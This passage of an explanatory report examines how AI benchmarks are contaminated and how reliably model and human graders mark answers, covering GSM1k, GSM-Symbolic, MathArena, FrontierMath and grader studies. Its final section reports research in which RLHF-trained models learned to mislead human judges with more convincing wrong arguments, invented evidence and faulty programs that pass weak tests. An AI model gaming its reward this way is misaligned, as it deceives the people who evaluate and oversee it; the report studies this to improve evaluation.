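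The definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP question asks for a program that flattens a nested list. This is a standard exercise, and a model that has seen it elsewhere has arguably just learned to program. But the team also showed that duplicates can raise scores without much wider benefit. They trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the unseen half. Its accuracy on True Detective, a similar test, stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence of no improvement because the model was already close to chance there.

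With a more realistic number of duplicates, four of each question per 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without duplicates. A model can therefore improve on new questions in a familiar style without getting better at related tasks, and comparing its scores on old questions and new ones of the same type won't reveal that gain. Sometimes the gain does extend to related tasks, as when duplicates of MBPP questions raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

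### A new twin for an old test

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with 1,319 test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, to find out how far models had memorised GSM8K. They matched the new problems to the originals in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

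A matching test like this is useful only if it is as hard as the original. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both tests. Zhang and colleagues also had 14 people solve problems for 15 minutes, but each person solved about four on average, too few to detect a small difference in difficulty.

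The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model that scores around 80%, the gap between the two tests has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is very unlikely to be chance, but a 2- or 3-point drop in one model could be.

Memorization seems to explain part of the drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to lose more on GSM1k, though the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability, but its developers had trained it with synthetic data about the steps of solutions, which may have shown it the reasoning without the questions. Developers can also inflate a score by using the test to choose between versions of a model, even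 if they never train on it.

Even the models whose scores dropped could do more than recite memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had seen GSM8K too but were good enough to solve new problems anyway. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that can already solve 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points from memorising the rest, so a small drop is poor evidence of clean training data. These results are now dated, because school problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

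### Old questions with new numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made a harder set, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question about how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, OpenAI's o1-mini wrongly subtracted five of Sunday's kiwis because they were described as "a bit smaller than average".

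| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models scored lower on the altered questions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The published figures seem to include a copying error, because five models have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. If those scores were correct, the basic Llama 3 8B would have gained almost 14 points when the numbers changed.

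The paper also treats the variation between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 versions of the test were more than 12 points apart. But the standard deviation of those scores was 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 that the binomial formula gives from chance alone for a model that gets 79% on 100 unrelated questions. With a standard deviation of 3.0, the best and worst of 50 scores should be about 13 points apart.

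A related problem is that the significance tests treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although it has a standard error of 2 to 5 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) makes this kind of statistical criticism. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

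Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and compared each question with its own variants, which detects real drops better than comparing totals. Only eight of the 20 changes were statistically significant. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. After accounting for this difference, only four of the eight changes remained significant. Separately, five of the eight were no longer significant under any of four other prompts, two of which had the model write a program to do the arithmetic.

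Scores can drop on altered questions because the model memorised the originals, because the new questions are harder, or by chance. In GSM-Symbolic, changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a memorised answer is still right when only the names change, but so would harder arithmetic. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

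The irrelevant clauses produced much larger drops, which noise cannot explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated that test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its clauses, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 questions. On the full set, the drops were close to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added clause a sensible reader might take into account, such as one giving a second price for the same item. On the remaining 117 questions, the models lost at most 2 points, and none of the losses was significant.

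The GPT-4o tested was the version current in 2024, so its improvement must come from the questions rather than from progress in the model. But a language model chose which questions to keep, and it may have kept those that are easy for language models. When a second model did the choosing, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant. This is fairly good evidence that the newer models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause. It doesn't fully excuse the 2024 models' mistakes, because smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

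### Competitions marked as they happen

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on mathematics competitions, usually within hours or days of the event. Each model answers every question four times. A program marks numerical answers, a model grader double-checks them, and people review the cases where the two disagree. By late 2025 the project had tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

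Balunovic and colleagues used the new questions to check scores on old ones. AIME, an American school contest, has 30 questions a year, and the 2025 paper could have been harder than the 2024 one. To allow for this, they compared the scores that people at the same rank got in each year. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40 points better. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest.

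This is strong evidence of contamination for QwQ-Preview-32B. It is weaker evidence for the other models, because with 30 questions a year, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 10 points. Many models did better on the 2024 questions, but that doesn't prove contamination either, since they all answered the same questions, which may have happened to suit them. The smaller gaps on HMMT make contamination more likely.

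A new competition can include problems similar to ones already online. The MathArena team found eight such problems in AIME 2025, most of them easy. The tests are also small. In MathArena's tests, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on 130 numerical problems, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, but that margin treats four answers to the same question as independent evidence. The margin could be as large as 4.9 points for the expected score on other problems of this kind.

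AI systems were already scoring above 90% on numerical competitions, which were running out of hard questions. First Proof (2026) applies a similar design to research mathematics. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems 24 hours to work on ten problems, had 30 experts mark the anonymous solutions, and published the whole record a few days later. The best system solved nine, two more than in the previous round. By the Wilson formula, a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from 60% to 98%.

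### Private tests and who can see them

Keeping the questions secret lets a tester reuse them, but testing a commercial chatbot usually requires sending them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k and relied on companies not to train on such data. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot check results on secret questions, and that a benchmark's makers can give some companies access and not others. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find, and Epoch AI had to deal with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026.

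The best-known case of unequal access is FrontierMath, a math benchmark run by Epoch AI. OpenAI funded it and can see some of the problems, but Epoch AI withholds others. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI would have access to them.

Even if OpenAI keeps its verbal promise not to train on the problems, it could use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions would each average 50% on problems like these, and their scores on a 300-question test vary independently. The best of the ten will score about 54% on average. Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so choosing the best one would inflate the score by less. Nothing public shows that OpenAI did this.

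Different scores for the same model don't prove misuse. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11%, but OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer. A fairer check would run one model under identical conditions on the problems OpenAI can see and on equally hard ones it can't. A much higher score on the visible problems would suggest contamination. Similar scores would make memorised answers unlikely but would not rule out the kind of training on similar questions that Spiesberger and colleagues studied.

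### Finding a solution and working one out

In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. The website that tracks Erdős's problems lists one as open if its owner, Thomas Bloom, doesn't know of a solution, and Bloom had missed these papers.

Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and the solutions were correct, but they were not evidence that GPT-5 could solve an unsolved problem. A grader who checks only for correctness will give a copied proof the same mark as an original one, so someone also has to search the earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many solutions fall between copied and original, because recombining known results can be real research.

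Models have since solved open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 and presented in July. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results in October, with machine-checked versions of proofs. These results are much better evidence of reasoning than a high score on an old test, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist.

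They don't give a success rate, though, because companies tend to announce only the problems a model solved. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five models $300 worth of computing for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. A fixed list reveals the failures, but someone still has to check whether a solution was already in print. At First Proof, experts also marked whether solutions credited earlier work, and they judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten had adequate citations.

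## Experiments on models that grade answers

Fresh, private questions keep a chatbot from scoring well from memory, but its answers still need grading, often by another language model. To test how well a model grades, researchers give it answers whose correct marks they already know, hide those marks, and count the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects.

The correct marks can come from people, from a program that checks the answers, or from researchers who write one right and one wrong reply to each question. People make mistakes, and a deliberately wrong reply may be easier to catch than a chatbot's own errors. Experiments also differ in what the grader sees besides the question and the reply, such as a reference answer, a rubric or a source document.

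### Two tests with very different results

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 models on a task that has no answer key. They had language models comment on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, telling each student what to fix. People marked every comment from six of the models as valid or invalid, and all 14 models then graded the same comments. The graders saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the corrected program that came with the comments, but no feedback written by a person.

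Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so the lenient grader in the earlier examples, with rates of 96% and 25%, is realistic. Percent agreement would still have been high, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The graders also tended to miss the same errors. Of the invalid comments, 26% got past all 14 graders and only 2% were caught by all 14, whereas 58% of the valid comments were accepted by all 14.

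Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. When 92.5% of the comments are valid, it would give a score of about 81%, while the lenient grader would give about 94%. Gemini's score would therefore be less accurate, even though it caught the most errors.

Current models grade short answers far better when they have the reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each grader saw the question, Gemini's answer and the reference answer. On average, 96.5% of the marks were correct.

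That figure is probably a little too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran each grader with three sets of instructions and two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 versions in all. If at least 90% of the versions agreed on an answer, they took the majority's mark as correct, so a mistake that nearly all the graders shared counted as correct grading. They marked only the other 47 answers by hand.

Most of the remaining mistakes were still false accepts (81% with the shortest instructions). At an error rate of 3.5%, that means roughly 17 false accepts and 4 false rejects in 600 answers, enough to raise a chatbot's score by about 2 points. Whether mistakes were false accepts or false rejects depended more on the grader than on anything else. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were false accepts, perhaps because another Gemini model had written the answers. On the 124 answers where a few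 versions disagreed with the rest, GPT-5.5 made only false rejects.

### Why graders accept wrong answers

One reason is that the grader doesn't know the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had six models answer 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers. The table shows how well three of these graders agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, on questions the grader itself had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong.

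| Grader | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, own answer as reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o had trouble grading answers to questions it got wrong, mainly because it did not know the correct answers. The questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard, which might also make their answers harder to grade, but GPT-4o agreed well with the analysts on those questions once it had a reference answer written by a person. Letting GPT-4o write the reference barely helped, because the reference then contained the model's mistake.

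A grader that can answer most of a benchmark's questions will look reliable on average but still grade the hardest ones badly, and those are the questions that separate the best chatbots from one another. Without an answer key, a weak model is also a poor grader of a stronger one.

A grader that doesn't know the answer tends to be lenient because a fluent reply often contains no sign that it is wrong. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the leniency, since the grader could instead reject everything. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that was given three documents and asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the documents did not contain enough information. A grader that saw only this reply looked for errors three times and found none. It then read the documents, one of which gave a price of $100 to $300 per square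 foot, and marked the reply wrong.

Graders that rate replies on a scale have the same problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 graders had no reference, their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most replies look good in isolation.

Thakur and colleagues used graders' marks on 400 trivia questions to estimate how often each grader guesses "correct" when it is unsure. They assumed that a grader gives the right mark with some probability and otherwise guesses. The estimate was 69% for GPT-4 Turbo and 90% for Llama 3 70B. Both gave the right mark without guessing about 87% of the time, so under this assumption they would accept about 9% and 12% of wrong answers, respectively. For JudgeLM-7B, a small grader, the estimated rate of guessing "correct" was only 19%.

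Fixing this by making the grader stricter may require a very high threshold for accepting answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes graders that estimate the probability that an answer is right and accept it if the probability exceeds a threshold. At the default threshold, they accepted 62% to 87% of all answers and 18% to 55% of the wrong ones. Getting the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma graders down to accepting 35% of answers required thresholds between 0.97 and 0.998. Most of the answers rejected at those thresholds were ones the grader had rated as probably correct.

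Models that grade answers often wrongly accept incomplete ones, even when they have the answer key. In the trivia experiment, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of replies that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave part of the answer. Llama 3 70B caught 23% of the partial answers. Some of the partial answers are debatable. One lists the five Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which many teachers would accept although it leaves out three of the numerals.

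Accepting unfinished work is a less debatable error. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well graders judge whether an AI system has completed a task on a computer, and accepting incomplete tasks made up two thirds of all their errors. It was the most common error for every grader, accounting for at least 48% of each one's mistakes. In other tests, including Thakur's, some graders accepted replies with no content, possibly because they marked the reference answer instead of the reply.

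Krumdick and colleagues found that models accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. Giving the models a reference answer written by a human reduced both their grading errors and their extra leniency toward their own answers.

### What a reference answer changes

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) compared marks given with and without a reference answer in three languages. Without one, the graders tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the marks, depending on the setting, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human marks.

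Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much extra information helps a grader, using 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, a collection of questions with one correct answer each. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a grader that marks at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer to be graded, 0.852 with a background text that contained the correct answer, and 0.919 with the reference answer itself.

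Kumar and colleagues point out that part of that gain arises because the right answers in HaluEval repeat the reference, so the grader can accept them by doing little more than comparing text. Wrong answers allow a fairer comparison. The grader caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the background text.

A reference answer can make grading less accurate when many different answers are acceptable. In another experiment, the same grader looked for false sentences in summaries of news articles. Its balanced accuracy was 0.769 when it saw only the article, but 0.618 when it also saw a good summary written by a person. With the human summary, it caught slightly more of the false sentences but rejected 70% of the true ones, up from 31%. Kumar and colleagues think it treated anything missing from the human summary as unsupported, even if it was in the article.

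The reference answer also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. When the researchers deliberately gave the grading models wrong references, the models marked many correct answers wrong.

### When the grader overrules the key

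A grader may also ignore a reference answer that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones, then had 13 graders mark two replies to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions should accept whichever reply matches the reference it was given.

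Many models did not follow the reference when it was replaced. On SciQ, a set of science questions, 98.5% of GPT-4o's marks were correct with the original references, but only 49.8% were correct when the replacement was another answer of the same type picked at random. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure fell from 96% to 36%. The most common error was rejecting a reply that agreed with the replacement. GPT-5 almost always followed the reference, and its accuracy fell by no more than 3 points on each of the four sets of questions.

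Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, apparently because reasoning gave it more chances to bring in its own beliefs. The drops were much smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs about.

The replacement answers in this experiment were false, so a grader that overruled them broke its instructions but was factually right. Overruling the key could also help a grader accept a correct answer when a benchmark's key is mistaken, but it causes grading errors when the key is right and the grader's own answer is wrong or out of date. In both cases, the tester can't tell whether the score reflects the key or the grader's own answers. GPT-5's results suggest that newer models are better at following the key, but the experiment included no other company's leading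 models.

### Graders that are too strict

Even a correct key may leave out valid answers, and a grader that follows it will then reject them. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared a grader's marks with the facts instead of the key. Out of 624 answers, a model grader given only the reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference lists were incomplete. They also had people look up the facts behind a sample of answers from EVOUNA, an existing collection of labeled answers. About 30% of the sampled answers labeled incorrect were right, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

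When many chatbots give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be incomplete. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), such shared answers revealed during development that the key lacked some valid synonyms.

Graders can also be strict about detail. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, and two of the researchers marked the same answers using the official answers and legal documents. The grader wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Since 72% of the answers were right, it accepted about 3% of the wrong ones and rejected 15% of the right ones. It gave a score of 62%, ten points too low.

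Many of the rejected answers agreed with the facts but were not specific enough for the grader. In Thakur's trivia experiment, graders made the opposite mistake and accepted such answers. The results may differ because standards for how complete an answer must be varied among the people as well as the models, so a benchmark's marking rules need to define that standard explicitly.

A missing reference doesn't always make a grader lenient. In Kumar's HaluEval experiment, the grader that saw only the question and the answer rejected 54% of correct answers. When it saw the answer without the question, it rejected 20%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the model to come up with its own answer and grade against that. The wording of the instructions also differed between the two conditions, so this explanation is uncertain.

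### Telling the grader to be strict

One possible remedy for a lenient grader is to instruct it to be harsh. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tried this on two university computer science exams. On the first, 570 students wrote programs worth up to 35 points, and two people graded each student independently. The two graders' totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two by 1.64 points. That comparison favours the model because averaging two people's marks removes some of their error, but Gemini 3 Flash also did better than a human grader in a fairer test.

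The researchers then added three sentences to the start of the instructions, telling the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". Of 17 open models, 14 differed from the human marks by at least 8 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave practically every student zero. Larger models did not consistently stay closer to the human marks.

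Mistral Small 24B was still 25 points off when "harsh" was replaced with "fair" and the other two sentences were kept, so the word "harsh" was not the problem. The ban on partial credit alone made two of three models stop grading, probably because it contradicted a marking scheme that awards partial credit. The leading closed models became stricter but kept grading. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 points to 4.4, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2.

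On the second exam, with 1,038 students, the same harsh instructions made ten of the open models worse and seven better. Most of the models had been marking this exam too generously, so the instructions offset an existing bias. The improvement therefore depended on this particular exam, and a tester could not have predicted it without human marks. The models were grading students' programs with partial credit, and the effect may be smaller for a grader that only marks short answers right or wrong.

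Detailed instructions are safer than harsh ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a one-line task description with long instructions that set out principles, a procedure and worked examples. With the long instructions, the share of mistakes that were false accepts fell from 81% to 52%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In 600 answers, that means about 11 false accepts and 10 false rejects instead of 17 and 4. The chatbot's score is closer to the truth because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

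### Better information or a better grader

As in Chandak's answer-matching test, a correct reference usually helps more than a more expensive grader. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people better when using human-written references than GPT-4o did when using references it had written itself. A model can also write the references if people check them, which is often less work than writing them. When people checked GPT-4o's answers and kept only the correct ones, most of the advantage of human-written references disappeared.

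Kumar and colleagues compared three graders whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, using 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The graders' balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents to between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The cheapest grader with the documents was far better than the most expensive one without them.

Rubrics have a less certain effect. On the first of Habibullah's exams, Gemini's cheapest model gave marks that were 1.8 points too low on average with the reference solution in its instructions, and 3.3 points too high without it. Removing the solution also increased the model's typical error by about 0.8 points, while removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of points changed it by at most 0.12. This suggests that the reference mattered more than the rubric, but the result doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's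 error fell by 3.1 points without the reference solution, and the best result from any open model came without the breakdown of points.

Looking up facts can help a grader make up for an incomplete answer key. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, that accepts any answer matching a reference. For other answers, it consults a short note that a model writes from Wikipedia. The model sees only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence which evidence it finds. On new answers, FactForm's average error on right answers was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary grader with the references. FactForm gave wrong answers slightly more credit, an average of 0.07 compared with 0.03. For a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, the ordinary grader would report a score of 57% and FactForm 66%.

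### Panels and human marks

Testers often use several graders and take the majority verdict. This works well when the graders make different mistakes. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the tone and toxicity of sentences, combining three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Using several graders helps much less when they make the same mistakes. The majority verdict of Jain's 14 graders caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

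Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Except in the last row, the table shows each method's largest difference from the human score across the six models that wrote comments.

| Method | Error in the score |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 points |
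| Majority of 14, original data | 14.8 points |
| Majority of 14, repaired data | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four of 14 | 2.8 points |
| Correction based on human marks for five models | 1.2 points |

The largest error was an underestimate. The worst single grader gave one model's comments 75.2%, when people had given them 92.8%. Much of the majority's error came from missing marks, because 9.7% of the graders' replies were unusable and the majority rule treated a comment as invalid unless enough graders had accepted it. Repairing the data reduced the error by 10 points, much more than switching from the repaired majority to the veto did.

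The veto still accepts 69% of invalid comments. Its scores are close to the truth because its false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel out when about 92% of the comments are valid. For a model whose comments were valid only half the time, the same rates would give a score of 82%. Jain and colleagues needed human marks to find that four votes was the best threshold, so a tester can't assume that threshold is best for another task.

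The method in the last row uses human marks for some models to estimate each grader's error rates, then corrects the scores of the others, much like the Rogan–Gladen correction. With no human marks, the error was 15.8 points. Human marks for one model were enough to match the veto, and marks for five reduced the error to 1.2. That last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because calibrating on five of the six models leaves only one to test. The 1.2 is therefore an average error for single models, while the other rows give the largest error among six. The method also assumes that a grader is equally lenient towards every model, which Fiedler showed can be badly wrong.

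A tester may not need many human marks. Jain's team spent about 200 hours marking comments from five models, or about 40 hours per model for roughly 1,000 comments each. At that rate, a tester could mark a random 200 comments from a new model in perhaps eight hours and estimate a score near 93% to within about 3.5 points either way, without a model grader.

Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams. The models then did as well as a human grader or better on both. Harsh instructions changed their average error by at most 0.32 points after this training, compared with as much as 20 points for some of them before. Training on one exam also improved grading on the other, though both were computer-science exams at the same university.

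Bavaresco (2025) presents JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of over 70,000 items with human judgments. Models' agreement with people varied widely, both between and within tasks. Bavaresco recommends checking a grader against human marks for the particular task before using it.

A cheaper check is to give the graders answers whose marks are obvious. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its three graders the reference solution to each case, the solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. A grader that gives good marks to the last two is too lenient, and the tester can find this out without paying a lawyer to mark essays.

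## Experiments on people who grade answers

Most tests of model graders treat human marks as correct. But people disagree with one another and accept wrong answers, so their marks need testing too.

### When experts disagree

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) describe a mock bar exam in Thailand. Forty-two students and legal practitioners, along with eight language models, answered three questions on civil and commercial law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the answers out of ten, without knowing that some candidates were models. All three marked the same 15 answers from five candidates. They worked independently, using the official marking regulation and a reference answer.

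The examiners' agreement on these answers was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Three language models given the same material reached 0.77. One answer received 1, 7 and 8 points from the examiners, and 5.5, 6 and 5.5 from the models.

Nearly all of the difference came from one question. On the other two, the examiners and the models both had an alpha of 0.75. On the disputed question, three candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation doesn't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points and the others gave them 6 to 8. A more detailed regulation could have settled this, but more careful reading probably would not have.

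Fifteen answers are too few to estimate the examiners' alpha precisely. Its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the calculation assumes the answers are unrelated, although they come from only five candidates. The researchers also deliberately left out the practice session in which examiners might have agreed on a common standard.

The models' higher agreement doesn't show that their marks were better, because graders that apply the same standard will agree whether or not the standard is right. Of the 26 models that marked the answers, 22 gave the disputed ones scores in or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none matched the strict one. The strict examiner's marks averaged 4.7 and the other two examiners' averaged 6.3, so the same answers would score 47% or 63% on a benchmark, depending on who marked them.

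Other law exams show similar disagreement. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on marking legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean the marks reflected only differences between the essays. In a German practice exam, 15 or 16 people marked each script with a reference solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.5 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

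Marking schemes narrow these gaps. In another German mock exam, the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. Nagl finds that schemes work best when they are written for a specific question and come with sample answers or training. Even then, some markers remain stricter than others. In law, shared criteria made marking consistent only when the markers also met to compare and adjust their marks.

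A detailed scheme can also hide differences that people notice easily. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers judged answers a model had written at three levels of quality. According to Nagl, lawyers who compared two answers at a time recovered the intended order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, while those who scored answers against a rubric reached only 0.15. Nobody had checked these rubrics against marked answers, so the problem may be with these particular rubrics rather than rubrics in general. Comparison is also a limited test of accuracy, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

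### Wrong answers that people accept

To measure how often people accept wrong answers, researchers need answers with known marks, as they do for model graders, because disagreement alone doesn't show this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write assertively, cautiously or in their usual style. Crowd workers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) then checked the replies for errors, and the researchers carefully checked some of the replies themselves. The table shows the share of replies in which each group found a factual error.

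| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p per pair of replies and a median of over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on each pair. The researchers checked only about 60 replies in each style, so their figures have standard errors of around 5 points. It is therefore uncertain whether assertive replies contained more errors, but chance cannot explain the 22-point gap between the crowd workers' and researchers' figures for those replies.

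In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for replies that people rate highly, or that a program predicts they would rate highly. The team applied it to two small models and had people judge replies from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

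For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes to choose between two answers about a long passage, after seeing the model's argument for one of them. For the programming questions, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
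|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests of the program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False accepts rose by about 24 points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs, although the models became barely more accurate. Tossing a coin between the two reading answers would mean accepting half of the wrong ones. The freelancers therefore did only slightly better than chance before the training, and much worse than chance afterwards.

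The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long to read in three minutes, so the freelancers had to rely largely on the model's argument. After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the students wrote. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the freelancers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

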